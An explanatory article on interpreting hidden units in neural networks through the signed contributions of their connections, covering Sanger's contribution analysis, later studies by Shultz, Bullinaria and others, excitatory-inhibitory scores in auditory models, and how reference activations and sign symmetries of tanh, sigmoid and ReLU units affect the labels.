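# Explaining hidden units in neural networks by the signed contributions of their connections

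## What is a signed contribution to a hidden unit?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small computing elements, called units or neurons, with weighted connections between them. Some units receive the data, some produce the answer, and the hidden units lie in between. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) describes hidden units as those whose desired states are not specified by the input or the desired output, so the training procedure determines what each one represents. Training therefore produces useful hidden units without recording what they do.

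A hidden unit adds up the signals on its incoming connections. A connection's signed contribution is the amount, positive or negative, that it adds to this sum. A positive contribution promotes the unit and a negative one suppresses it. The contributions for one input or for many can be used to explain why the unit responds as it does. Methods that do this have no common name. They go back to the "contribution analysis" that Sanger published in 1989, and researchers now use the same arithmetic in diagrams of language models.

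### The sum inside a unit

Every connection runs from a sending unit to a receiving unit and has a weight, a number that training sets and that afterwards stays the same whatever the input. The activation of the sending unit changes from input to input. The contribution of the connection is the product of the two. Adding the contributions of all incoming connections to the bias, a constant that belongs to the receiving unit, gives the net input:

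net input = bias + sum of (weight × sending activation)

In symbols, z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ. Every method in the family starts from this identity. Hinton called z the "total input", and many later authors call it the "pre-activation".

Hinton began with a threshold that the incoming signals have to exceed, then replaced it with an extra connection from a sender whose activity is always 1. The weight on that connection is the bias. It equals the threshold with the sign reversed, and training adjusts it like any other weight. The bias adds the same term to the sum for every input, so it helps explain how much support the unit needs but cannot explain why the unit responded to one picture and not to another.

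The unit then passes its net input through an activation function. The two bounded functions that matter most for the history of these methods are the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with outputs between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), with the same S shape but outputs between −1 and 1. Both are nearly linear around zero and flatten out on either side, so a very large net input produces almost the same output as a large one. This flattening, called saturation, slows training in deep networks, which is why, as *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) recounts, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) has largely replaced tanh in hidden layers. ReLU returns zero for a negative net input and leaves a positive one unchanged. The identity above holds for all of these functions because it describes the sum before the activation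 function is applied.

### A worked example

Take a tanh unit with three incoming connections and a bias of −0.5.

| Connection | Sending activation | Weight | Contribution | Effect on the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.8 | promotes |
| Second | −0.8 | −1.5 | +1.2 | promotes |
| Third | 0.5 | −3.0 | −1.5 | suppresses |

The contributions sum to 1.5. The bias takes off 0.5, so the net input is 1.0, and the unit's output is tanh(1.0) = 0.762.

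The second connection promotes the unit even though its weight is negative, because its sending unit has an activation of −0.8, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. If that activation changed to +0.8 and nothing else changed, the contribution would become −1.2, the net input would drop to −1.4 and the output to −0.885. Whether a connection promotes or suppresses a unit therefore depends on the input as well as the weight, at least when sending activations can take either sign.

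### Why the product and not its factors

The three connections rank differently in each column of the table. Their order is third, first, second by size of weight; first, second, third by size of activation; and first, third, second by size of contribution. Only the last column holds the amounts that the unit added up.

A contribution here is the product of a sending unit's activation and its connection weight, as defined by Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane (1994) in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*. Sanger made the general argument for using this product, and Shultz and Elman repeated it in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*. They argued that a connection may contribute little if either the weight or the activation is small, even when the other is large. Sanger's own definition also multiplied the product by the sign of the correct output, which changes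 what a positive contribution means.

*A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) gives a small example of how the weight affects a contribution. Two of the three inputs to an output unit have the same value, so they would look equally important from their values alone, but one contributes 0.6 and the other 4 because their weights differ. The third input contributes −1.2, which brings the total to 3.4.

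The product of activation and weight also helps explain why a unit outputs zero. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) use a toy layer of three ReLU units that all receive the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One unit has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, and its output is 0.00. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of about −0.67, −1.80 and −0.55. More than half of the suppression comes through the middle connection, which can't be determined from the output alone.

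Research on large language models uses the same product under other names. Researchers first train a transcoder, a sparse and more readable substitute for a block of the model, and call its units features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) then draw a graph for a single prompt, in which the strength of the edge from one feature to a later one is the sending feature's activation times a weight. The strengths of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its net input, but only because Ameisen and colleagues hold certain non-linear parts of the model fixed at their values on that prompt. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives the same product for image models under similar conditions. Its formula covers only the features active on the given image and treats the model's normalisation step as plain scaling.

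*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) calls the activation the input-dependent part of the product and the weight the input-invariant part. Its results with each part alone support Sanger fairly well. Connections with large weights are not always strong when the model processes real text, since many features depend on context. Activations, in turn, do not always reveal which words trigger a feature, and a language model given only highlighted activations often returns an empty description such as "variety of words on variety of topics." For features that respond to particular words regardless of context, however, Golimblevskaia and colleagues derived descriptions from the weights and checked that the candidate words activated the feature. These descriptions matched or beat those of existing methods. The weight carries most of the information when the sender's behaviour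 hardly varies with context.

### Incoming and outgoing contributions

The incoming contributions described so far explain why a unit is active, but not how it affects later units, which depends on its outgoing weights. Suppose the tanh unit above, with its output of 0.762, connects to two later units with weights of 1.5 and −2.0. It contributes +1.14 to the first and −1.52 to the second, promoting one and suppressing the other.

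Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, borrow two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. They use "contribution" for the two combined, meaning a hidden unit's effect on the network's final output, rather than for the single-connection products of the worked example. They measured activations and contributions in ResNet-50, an image classifier, across 50,000 images. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels (groups of units that detect the same feature at different places in the image) than activations were, which means that many channels are active on an image but have little effect on its classification.

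A unit can also be highly active and push the output down. ReLU activations are never negative, so the activation alone doesn't show the direction of the unit's effect. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) raised this point against the common use of activation as a measure of importance. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each hidden unit has a single outgoing weight, whose sign gives the direction. *Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* (2020) uses this sign to sort hidden units into positive and negative ones, and reads the incoming weights separately to see what each unit responds to. In deeper networks, a unit's effect on the final output passes through further activation functions, so multiplying its activation by an outgoing weight is no longer enough to calculate that effect.

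### Where a bound can act

Calling a network's contributions "bounded" can mean several things, because a squashing function can act at different points in the calculation.

If the sending units are sigmoid or tanh units, their activations never exceed 1 in size, so no contribution can exceed the size of its weight. In the worked example, the three contributions must stay within ±2.0, ±1.5 and ±3.0, and the net input must stay between −7.0 and 6.0. The input in the example produces contributions at 90%, 80% and 50% of their limits. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so a ReLU unit with an activation of 20 contributes 2.0 through a weight of only 0.1. Small weights are therefore less safe to ignore in modern networks.

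A receiving unit usually bounds its summed net input with a tanh or sigmoid function. The contributions still add up exactly to the net input, because the function is applied after the addition, but the output doesn't change in proportion to them. Removing the first connection's +1.8 lowers the net input from 1.0 to −0.8 and the output by 1.43. Removing the third connection's −1.5 raises the net input to 2.5 but the output by only 0.23, because the curve flattens as the net input rises. Contributions of similar size can therefore affect the output very differently, and dividing the output of 0.762 among the connections requires further assumptions.

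The remaining possibility is to squash each contribution separately before adding them. This keeps one huge term from dominating a chart, but it breaks the identity. In the worked example, tanh(1.8) = 0.947, tanh(1.2) = 0.834 and tanh(−1.5) = −0.905, which add up to 0.875, while the unit's output is 0.762. Including the squashed bias moves the total further from the output, to 0.413. The proportions change too: the first contribution is 1.5 times the second before squashing but only 1.14 times the second afterwards. The total can even change sign. Contributions of +3, −1 and −1 with no bias give a net input of +1, so the unit is clearly on, but the squashed terms sum to −0.53, and a reader of the chart would wrongly conclude that the negative contributions outweighed the positive one.

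A decomposition has to apply the squashing function where the network does, and this unit adds its products before squashing the sum. Some other networks do apply a function to each connection. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) describes an architecture in which each connection has its own function of one variable and the nodes only add. In such a network, with tanh on each of our three products, the correct value of the node would be 0.875. A rough biological counterpart is the saturating synapse, which *Frequency control in synchronized networks of inhibitory neurons* defines as one whose response levels off at a fixed value however fast the sending cell fires.

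### From the numbers to an explanation

With the identity in place, the methods follow the same three steps:

1. Decompose the net input into one contribution per connection.
2. Classify each contribution by its sign, as promoting or suppressing.
3. Match the resulting pattern to an explanation, such as a rule, a list of reasons or a written description.

The decomposition is arithmetic, and classification needs little more than an agreed meaning for the sign, but matching involves judgement. Suppose the three senders in the worked example stood for "has wings", "lives in water" and "has fur". The unit is then active because the animal has wings and does not live in water, and despite some fur. The rule "winged, not aquatic, not furry" would be wrong even for this input, since the animal is somewhat furry and the unit is still active. With the other two activations unchanged, fur turns the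 net input negative only when its own activation exceeds about 0.83, a threshold that the verbal rule leaves out.

The labels were also an assumption. In a real network the senders are often hidden units themselves, and the contributions give the exact amount each one supplied but not what it represents. An explanation of one unit therefore depends on explanations of the units before it, and a wrong label on a sender carries over into the explanation of the receiver, even when the contributions are exact.

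## How did early researchers use contributions to read hidden units?

In 1988 Gorman and Sejnowski published an early study of a trained hidden layer, *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*. Their network classified sonar echoes as coming from either a metal cylinder or a roughly cylindrical rock. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description of the data set that Scott Fahlman maintained, gives the design. The data set had 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from the rock, each stored as 60 numbers between 0 and 1 representing the energy in different frequency bands. The network had 60 inputs, two output units and a single hidden layer of 2 to 24 units, and they also ran it with no hidden units.

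Hidden units improved accuracy on unseen echoes. When Gorman and Sejnowski divided the echoes at random, the network classified 77.1% of unseen echoes correctly without hidden units and 84.7% with 12. Some of the random divisions gave poor results, presumably because the training echoes under-represented certain angles to the target. Gorman and Sejnowski therefore clustered the echoes by the similarity of their 60 input values and split each cluster between a training set and a test set. With this more balanced division, the scores were 73.1% without hidden units and 90.4% with 12. The clustering used only input values and no weights, so these clusters are not groups of contributions and don't show what any hidden unit responds to.

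A network with 60 inputs and 12 hidden units has 720 connections into its hidden layer. Each connection makes one contribution per input pattern, so 208 sonar echoes produce 149,760 contributions. Researchers need a way to summarise these contributions to interpret the hidden layer with them.

### Sanger's contribution analysis

Sanger proposed such a summary in 1989. He worked with outgoing contributions, those that hidden units make to output units. He tried it on a small version of NETtalk, a network by Sejnowski and Rosenberg that learns to convert written English into speech sounds. Shultz and Elman describe the procedure, which has three steps:

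1. For every input pattern, calculate the contribution of every hidden unit to every output unit, and multiply it by the sign of the correct output. Store the results in a three-dimensional array of output unit × hidden unit × input pattern.
2. Cut a two-dimensional slice from the array by fixing either one output unit or one hidden unit.
3. Apply principal components analysis to the slice.

For example, with 10 output units, 20 hidden units and 100 input patterns, the array would hold 20,000 numbers. The slice for one output unit would be a table of 20 hidden units by 100 patterns, showing how each hidden unit contributes to that output. The slice for one hidden unit would be a table of 10 output units by 100 patterns, showing which outputs that unit affects and for which patterns.

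Principal components analysis (PCA) replaces many related measurements with a few new ones. It treats each input pattern as a point in a space with one axis per contribution. The first component is the line along which the points spread out most, and each later component is the line of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the earlier ones. Each component accounts for a percentage of the total variance, which measures the spread. A pattern's score is its position along a component, and a contribution's loading is the strength of its link to that component. Researchers plot the scores to see which inputs a component separates, then look at the loadings to see which units are responsible.

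Suppose two hidden units contribute +2 and +1 to an output unit on half of the patterns, and −2 and −1 on the other half. Their contributions always change together, so one component accounts for all the variance and the two units effectively serve one function. If the signs varied independently, there would be two components, with 80% and 20% of the variance, because the variances of the contributions are 4 and 1.

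### Networks with connections that skip layers

Sanger's array rests on the assumption that everything reaching the output comes from one hidden layer. That assumption fails for cascade-correlation, a training method by Fahlman and Lebiere. The method starts with direct connections from inputs to outputs and no hidden units, then adds hidden units one at a time, each normally forming a new layer. Every unit also connects to all the later layers, so much of the signal that reaches the output bypasses any one hidden layer.

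Shultz and Elman adapted contribution analysis to these networks by including every connection that ends at an output unit, whether it starts at an input or at a hidden unit. For a given connection and input pattern they calculated

c = w × a × 2t

where w is the weight, a the sending activation and t the target, meaning the correct output. The targets were −0.5 and +0.5, so 2t is −1 or +1. For targets of 0 and 1 Sanger had used 2t − 1, which gives the same two values. A positive c means that the connection pushes the output towards the correct answer. (Whether that is the best target for the sign is a separate question.) Shultz and Elman collected the values in a flat table of connections by input patterns, which made Sanger's slicing unnecessary. The table omits connections between hidden units, so it can't show how later hidden units build on earlier ones.

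They then applied PCA to the correlations between contributions, dropped components that explained little of the variance, and rotated the remaining ones to make them easier to interpret. They trained three networks on each version of three tasks.

Continuous XOR has two inputs, and the output should be positive when exactly one of them is large. Two components were enough for this task. The 100 training patterns formed four clusters of 25, one for each combination of large and small inputs. The hidden units separated the clusters jointly, and neither component had a clear separate role.

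In the arithmetic task, a network received two integers from 0 to 9 and a comparison number, and had to indicate whether the sum or product of the integers was greater than, less than or equal to that number. In networks that only added, one component separated "greater" from "less", with "equal" in between, and another separated "equal" from the other two. Shultz and Elman concluded that the hidden unit's main role was to detect equality. It did not need to add, because the output units already sum their inputs. Multiplication is not linear, and in networks that only multiplied, hidden units also contributed to the main component.

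Networks that learned both operations had three components. In the network that Shultz and Elman describe in detail, these accounted for 30.2%, 21.9% and 20.2% of the variance. The first and second components together separated "greater" answers from the others. The third separated "equal" from "less", and also multiplication from addition among the "greater" answers. The second and third together separated the two operations among the "less" answers. The network had clearly separated both answers and operations, but a reader could not label any single component "multiplication".

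The two-spirals task was harder. Two interlocking spirals, each with 97 points, wrap three times around a centre, and the network must identify which spiral a point belongs to. Shultz and Elman marked the points with extreme scores on each component. These points formed a tilted hourglass covering about half of both spirals. Whenever a point was marked, so was the one directly opposite on the other spiral. The components therefore revealed a symmetry that the network was using, but not how it told the spirals apart.

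### Doubts about the target sign

Shultz and Elman suspected that the factor 2t was hiding the difference between the two spirals, and the arithmetic supports this. For every point (x, y) on one spiral, the point (−x, −y) lies on the other. A direct connection from the first input contributes wx for one point and −wx for its opposite. The two targets also have opposite signs, so multiplying by 2t makes the two contributions equal and removes the sign difference that distinguishes the spirals.

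Scaling contributions by the factor 2t can also add a pattern that the network did not produce. The scaled contribution of the bias is its weight multiplied by the sign of the target. On the arithmetic task, the two output units had the target signs (+, −) for "greater", (−, +) for "less" and (+, +) for "equal". Those signs alone put "equal" midway between the other two, as the main component did. In the multiplication networks, bias contributions did load on that component. Without the factor 2t, the bias contributes the same amount for every input and drops out of the analysis.

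Shultz and Elman also had a more general objection. A network uses targets only to correct its errors during training, not to process inputs, so a description of what it has learned should arguably leave them out. But unscaled contributions no longer show whether a connection helped or hindered the correct answer.

Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, repeated the analysis without the target sign and reported more interesting insights. The results on continuous XOR supported this, with one component now separating positive from negative outputs and two others following the inputs x and y. But on arithmetic, as Shultz and colleagues later acknowledged, the largest components followed the input numbers, smaller ones separated answers and operations only in pieces, and none isolated "equal". The analysis still did not separate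 the spirals, and Shultz and Oshima-Takane left those results out of their paper because they were unclear.

### Putting the weights back

The remaining problem was the use of correlations. PCA on correlations standardises all contributions to the same variance. A connection's weight is constant across input patterns and multiplies a varying activation, so standardising cancels the size of the weight. In the example of two hidden units that vary independently, suppose both activations are ±1 and the weights are 2 and 1. Standardising changes the contributions' shares of the variance from 80% and 20% to 50% each, as if the weights were equal. Sanger had argued for contributions because they combine weights with activations, but correlations discard most of what the weights add.

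Shultz and colleagues therefore used covariances, which keep each contribution's own variance. The results on the three tasks were clearer than before:

| Task | Shultz and Elman: target sign, correlations | Shultz and Oshima-Takane: no target sign, correlations | Shultz and colleagues: no target sign, covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous XOR | Four clusters, no clear job for either component | Separate components for x, y and the output | The same three jobs, with the output as the largest component (44.3%) |
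| Arithmetic, both operations | Answers and operations separated by components in combination | Mostly input numbers | Answer (51.1%), operation (20.2%), then the two integers (10.6% and 7.0%) |
| Two spirals | Symmetry only | Symmetry only (unpublished) | Two components together separate most points |

On the spirals, two components with 20.7% and 9.8% of the variance separated all but 22 of the 194 points. The network classified every point correctly, so other components must have separated those 22. The largest component, with 40.7%, followed the input x. PCA ranks components by how much the contributions vary along them, and on this task the component with the most variation did not determine the class.

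Some of the new components are weaker evidence about hidden units than they seem. Shultz and colleagues remark that the XOR networks represented x and y although nobody had trained them to. But x and y connect directly to the output in these networks, so the table includes each input multiplied by its weight and inevitably varies somewhat with both. The same applies to the component for the arithmetic operation. One input unit encodes the operation as 0 or 1, and its contributions were strongly associated with that component. The component for the answer is better evidence about hidden units, because no single input carries the answer. On XOR, the loadings show that three of the hidden units played a major part in this component.

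### Different networks, same distinctions

Every training run produced a different network. The three XOR networks in the covariance study had five or six hidden units, the arithmetic networks seven or eight, and the spiral networks between 12 and 16. The signs and sizes of their weights also differed. In Shultz and Elman's study, the components varied too. The multiplication networks had three or four components, and the hourglass on the spirals pointed in a different direction in each network.

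All three networks trained on each task nevertheless drew the same distinctions. The XOR networks all separated the four combinations of inputs, and the arithmetic networks all separated the three answers. What one can claim from a single network is limited, because a statement such as "the third hidden unit detects equality" may be true of that network and false of the next. The broader finding that the networks separate equal from unequal answers held across the runs.

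The agreement is weaker evidence than it may look, because any network that has mastered the arithmetic task must separate the three answers somehow. Agreement on something the task did not require, such as the mirror symmetry that all the spiral networks shared, is stronger evidence. The sample is also small, with three networks per task, all built by the same training method.

### Contributions against other ways of reading a hidden layer

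In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria compared several methods on one network, a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units. The network learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable words without error, including irregular ones. This makes it a useful test, because a method that puts an irregular word in the wrong group must be misdescribing the network.

Clustering the words by their hidden activations failed the test because it grouped "pint" with words like "tint", and "give" with words like "gibe", although the network pronounced all of them correctly. PCA on the activations misplaced many of the same words. Its first three components covered only about 24% of the variance, too little to represent the activations faithfully in two or three dimensions. Neither method accounts for the output weights, so a hidden unit with almost no effect on the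 pronunciation counts as much as one that determines it.

Bullinaria next tried discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates groups chosen in advance. His groups were words with the short "i" of "hit" and words with the long "i" of "pint". With 160 words, the method separated the groups perfectly, but it did the same when he assigned the words to the two groups at random. With 300 hidden units and so few words, some direction will separate almost any grouping, whether or not the network uses that direction.

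The simplest method worked best. For each speech sound, Bullinaria used the net input of that sound's output unit, which he called an output weight projection. Plotting the net input for short "i" against that for long "i" separated the two groups of words cleanly. Irregular words such as "pint" fell on the correct side but close to the border, as did words like "hive" whose spelling has more than one common pronunciation. The direction found by discriminant analysis was 113° away from the one the network used. In a network with only 30 hidden units, the angle shrank to 24°, so unused capacity accounted for much of the difference.

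These output projections keep only the total of the contributions, so they show how strongly the network selects a sound but not which hidden units are responsible. To identify those units, Bullinaria returned to individual contributions and changed the sign convention again. He multiplied each contribution by the sign of the output unit's net input, so that a positive contribution supports the network's actual output. The resulting sign matches Sanger's when that output is right and is the opposite when it is wrong.

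### Predicting the effects of damage

Bullinaria and Chater used contributions to predict what happens when a network loses a connection or a hidden unit. They divided each contribution by the net input, including the threshold, to get a ratio C. If C is greater than 1, removing that contribution reverses the sign of the net input, which changes the answer in a network with nearly binary outputs. In the earlier worked example, the first connection had a C of 1.8, and removing it turned the net input negative. Removing two contributions together can also reverse the sign if each has a C above 0.5, and in general removing N contributions can do so if each has a C above 1/N.

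In a simple test model, they counted the input patterns that depended on at least one contribution with C above 1. In the smallest networks that could learn the task, every pattern did. The number fell as hidden units were added and reached zero in networks with more than about 150 hidden units. Bullinaria found it worrying that a reasonably robust network needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

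He also examined damage to the whole network by shrinking all the weights and thresholds in the reading model by the same factor. This moved every hidden activation towards 0.5 and every output unit's net input towards a large negative value. The words moved across the plot in roughly parallel paths, so those nearest a border crossed it first. These were mainly rare irregular words, which the network began to pronounce as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error.

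Hidden units are harder to read in a network that has more of them than it needs. In a minimal network, single contributions are large enough to decide the answer, so naming the one or two largest explains a good deal. When there are many spare units, each contribution is small compared with the total, so an explanation has to describe what groups of units do together.

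## When is a connection promoting and when is it suppressing?

Sanger judged the sign of a contribution against the correct output, Bullinaria judged it against the network's actual output, and Shultz and colleagues left the sign unchanged. The same connection can therefore be labelled promoting under one convention and suppressing under another, even when the underlying numbers are the same. The label also depends on what an activation of zero means, on which direction of the hidden unit's activation counts as positive, and on how one adds up the effects when an input reaches the output by several routes.

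### What the connection promotes

The tanh unit in the three-connection example had contributions of +1.8, +1.2 and −1.5, a bias of −0.5 and an output of 0.762. Suppose it feeds a later unit through a weight of −2.0. The +1.8 connection promotes the hidden unit. Without it, the hidden unit's output would be −0.664, and its contribution to the later unit would be +1.33 instead of −1.52. The connection therefore suppresses the later unit by lowering its net input by 2.85. If the later unit should be low for this input, the connection helps the network reach the correct answer, which is what Sanger's target sign was meant to show.

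In a network with one hidden layer, multiplying the sign of a connection's contribution by the sign of the hidden unit's outgoing weight gives the direction of the effect on the output. This works for tanh and sigmoid units because their outputs always rise with their net input. But most hidden units have several outgoing weights, so the same connection can promote one later unit and suppress another. The unit in the example also had a weight of 1.5 to another later unit, which the +1.8 connection promotes.

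Many classifiers use softmax, a function that turns a score for each class into a set of probabilities, and this makes the sign of a contribution to any single class arbitrary. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes one can make to a network's weights without changing its behaviour. One such change is to add the same number to all of a hidden unit's weights to the class scores before a softmax. Suppose the two later units are the scores for "cat" and "dog", with weights of 1.5 and −2.0 from our hidden unit. The hidden unit contributes +1.14 to "cat" and −1.52 to "dog". If we add 3 to both weights, it contributes +3.43 and +0.76 and seems to promote both, yet the probabilities are the same, because the gap between the two contributions is still 2.67. The sign of that gap shows that the hidden unit promotes "cat" relative to "dog" with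 either set of weights.

Gallant (1987) gives a small example of such a competition in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*. Three possible conclusions each have a weighted sum, and the one with the highest sum wins. One input has weights of 2, 2 and 3 to the three conclusions. When this input is true, it promotes the first conclusion by adding 2 to its sum, but it also adds 3 to the third conclusion's sum, so the first conclusion's sum falls by 1 relative to the third's.

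### The excitatory-inhibitory score

In auditory neuroscience, a single formula combines the signs of the incoming and outgoing weights. Harper, Schoppe and colleagues (2016), in *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity*, recorded 76 neurons in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised ferrets while playing natural sounds, and trained a small network to imitate each neuron. Each network had 680 inputs, for the sound level in 34 frequency bands at 20 points over the previous 100 milliseconds. These fed 20 hidden tanh units and a single output, the predicted firing rate. A penalty on the size of the weights left only one to seven hidden units per network with a substantial effect. Harper and colleagues gave each of these an inhibitory/excitatory (IE) score:

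IE = sign(v) × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Here v is the outgoing weight and w₁ to wₙ are the incoming weights. The score runs from −1, fully inhibitory, to +1, fully excitatory. In *A dynamic network model of temporal receptive fields in primary auditory cortex*, Rahman, Willmore and colleagues (2019) explain that a unit scores +1 if its outgoing weight is positive and none of its incoming weights is negative, or if its outgoing weight is negative and none of its incoming weights is positive. When all the weights are negative, sound reduces the hidden unit's activity, so the unit inhibits the output less and the output rises.

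The incoming weights in our example are 2.0, −1.5 and −3.0. They add up to −2.5, and their sizes add up to 6.5, so the IE score is −0.38 for the later unit with the weight of 1.5 and +0.38 for the one with −2.0. The negative score marks the hidden unit as inhibitory, although its contribution for the example input is +1.14. The two can differ in sign because the score describes what happens when all the inputs rise together. If all three activations rose by 0.1, the hidden unit's net input would fall by 0.25. Considering such a rise is sensible when the inputs are sound levels, because it means a louder sound, but it makes less sense when they stand for things like wings and fur.

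Harper and colleagues classified 131 hidden units as excitatory and 115 as inhibitory using only the sign of each unit's score. A unit with a score of 0.02, whose positive and negative weights almost balance, is therefore in the same excitatory class as a unit with a score of 1.

### What counts as zero

A contribution compares the sender's actual activation with an activation of 0, which may stand for "absent", "average" or "unknown", depending on the input coding.

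Gallant coded true as +1 and false as −1, and an unknown input added nothing. His main example is a fictional lemonade factory with eight gauges, each of which either reports a problem or does not. The network uses these readings to choose between eight possible faults and a ninth conclusion, that everything is working. The ninth conclusion has a bias of 7 and weights of −3, −3, −3, 1, −3, −7, −7 and −1. (The network has no hidden units, but a hidden unit adds up its inputs in the same way.) If no gauge reports a problem, all eight inputs are −1, so the seven gauges with negative weights promote the ninth conclusion. The eight gauges contribute 26 in total, and the bias brings the sum to 33.

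If we instead code "no problem" as 0 and "problem" as 1, we have to double the weights and raise the bias from 7 to 33 to keep every sum the same. When no gauge reports a problem, each contributes 0, and the whole 33 comes from the bias. The network gives the same answers as before, but the explanation has changed from "none of the gauges reports a problem" to "this is the network's default".

Neither explanation is wrong, but Gallant's coding is more useful to someone who wants to know which observations supported the conclusion. It also distinguishes a normal reading from an unchecked gauge. With 0 and 1, an unchecked gauge entered as 0 would look the same as a normal reading.

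More generally, we can measure a contribution against any reference activation r:

contribution against r = w × (a − r)

The remaining amount, w × r, moves into the bias, so the net input doesn't change, but the sign of the contribution may. The middle connection in our example has an activation of −0.8 and a weight of −1.5, so it contributes +1.2 against a reference of 0. Against a reference of −1, the lowest output of a tanh sender, it contributes −1.5 × 0.2 = −0.3. The connection therefore promotes the unit relative to a sender at 0 but slightly suppresses it relative to a sender that is fully off.

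Harper and colleagues rescaled their sound levels to have an average of 0, so a below-average level is a negative input and makes a negative contribution through a positive weight. A pause between two noises can therefore suppress a hidden unit in this sense, even though no sound has inhibited it.

### Turning a unit round

The tanh function has the property that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). As a result, we can reverse the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights all at once, and the network will compute exactly the same function. Applied to the example, this gives:

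| | Original unit | Flipped unit |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 2.0, −1.5, −3.0 | −2.0, 1.5, 3.0 |
| Incoming contributions | +1.8, +1.2, −1.5 | −1.8, −1.2, +1.5 |
| Bias | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Net input | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Output | 0.762 | −0.762 |
| Outgoing weights | 1.5, −2.0 | −1.5, 2.0 |
| Outgoing contributions | +1.14, −1.52 | +1.14, −1.52 |

All the incoming labels have swapped, but the later units receive the same contributions as before. A description such as "this unit detects winged animals" would become "this unit detects the lack of wings", and both would fit the network equally well.

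A network with 20 hidden tanh units has 2²⁰ equivalent versions, or just over a million, that differ only in the signs of their hidden units. Reordering the units gives even more. Testing the network on more inputs will not show which version is right, because they all produce the same outputs. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which a network's outputs determine all of its weights and biases, apart from the order and signs of the hidden units.

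Flipping a hidden unit changes neither its IE score nor its contributions to the output. The IE score stays the same because the unit's outgoing weight and the sum of its incoming weights both change sign. If the hidden units used by Shultz and colleagues were symmetric around zero, this may partly explain why they found that the signs of the weights varied between training runs while the contributions to the output looked similar each time.

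However, multiplying the incoming sign by the outgoing sign does not always help. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also considers even activation functions, such as z², which give the same output for z and −z. For units with these functions, reversing the signs of the incoming weights and bias while keeping the outgoing weights fixed changes the product of the two signs without changing the network's behaviour.

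### Choosing an orientation

The network does not fix the orientation of a tanh unit, so researchers choose one. Harper and colleagues flipped every hidden unit whose incoming weights had a negative sum. After that, a unit was excitatory if its outgoing weight was positive and inhibitory if that weight was negative. Our example unit's incoming weights add up to −2.5, so Harper and colleagues would have used the version in the right-hand column of the table.

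Some of their findings depend on this choice. The excitatory units mostly operated near the bottom of the activation function, and the inhibitory ones closer to its middle. Flipping a unit moves it from the bottom of the curve to the top, so "near the bottom" has a meaning only once the orientation is fixed. They also reversed the signs of the incoming weights in their pictures of inhibitory units, to show the effect on the output instead of on the hidden unit. They warned that the large inhibitory areas in these pictures would not necessarily appear in recordings from real neurons. In a brain, sound would probably excite a cell that then inhibits the next one.

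Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, used a different rule. They trained networks to predict the next 15 milliseconds of a sound from the previous 200, then compared the hidden units with neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets. In the real neurons, excitation by the most recent sound comes first, followed by a longer period of inhibition. Singer and colleagues flipped the signs of their hidden units where necessary to put excitation first, so the fact that the model and the neurons share this order is not evidence for the model. The model's greater sensitivity to recent sound does count as evidence, because they measured it from squared weights, which flipping the signs does not change.

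The hidden units in this model were sigmoids, and for these the flip needs a correction. A sigmoid's output is never negative, and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). If we reverse the incoming weights and the bias, the output s becomes 1 − s. To keep the later unit's net input the same, we have to reverse the outgoing weight v and also add the original v to the later unit's bias:

b + v × s = (b + v) + (−v) × (1 − s)

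Flipping a sigmoid unit reverses the signs of its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight v, and adds the original v to the later unit's bias b. (Singer and colleagues print the new bias as −b + v, but the minus sign before b seems to be a slip.) For example, a unit with a net input of 1.0 and an outgoing weight of −2.0 has an output of 0.731 and contributes −1.46. After the flip, its output is 0.269 and it contributes +0.54, but the later unit's bias falls by 2.0, so the total is still −1.46. The flip therefore reverses the outgoing label as well as the incoming ones, so "suppresses the output when present" becomes "promotes the output when absent".

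Harper and colleagues convert their tanh units into sigmoid units, which they present as a way to resolve the ambiguity. The conversion settles the reference, since each unit's lowest output becomes 0. Their rule about the sum of the incoming weights settles the orientation, which the conversion leaves open because sigmoid units also have two orientations.

### Why ReLU signs survive

A ReLU unit with a net input of 1.0 has an output of 1.0. If we flip the signs of its incoming weights and bias, the net input becomes −1.0 and the output becomes 0, so no outgoing weight can restore the original contribution. The unit is active on only one side of its threshold, so the signs of its incoming weights and bias affect which inputs it responds to and therefore what the network computes.

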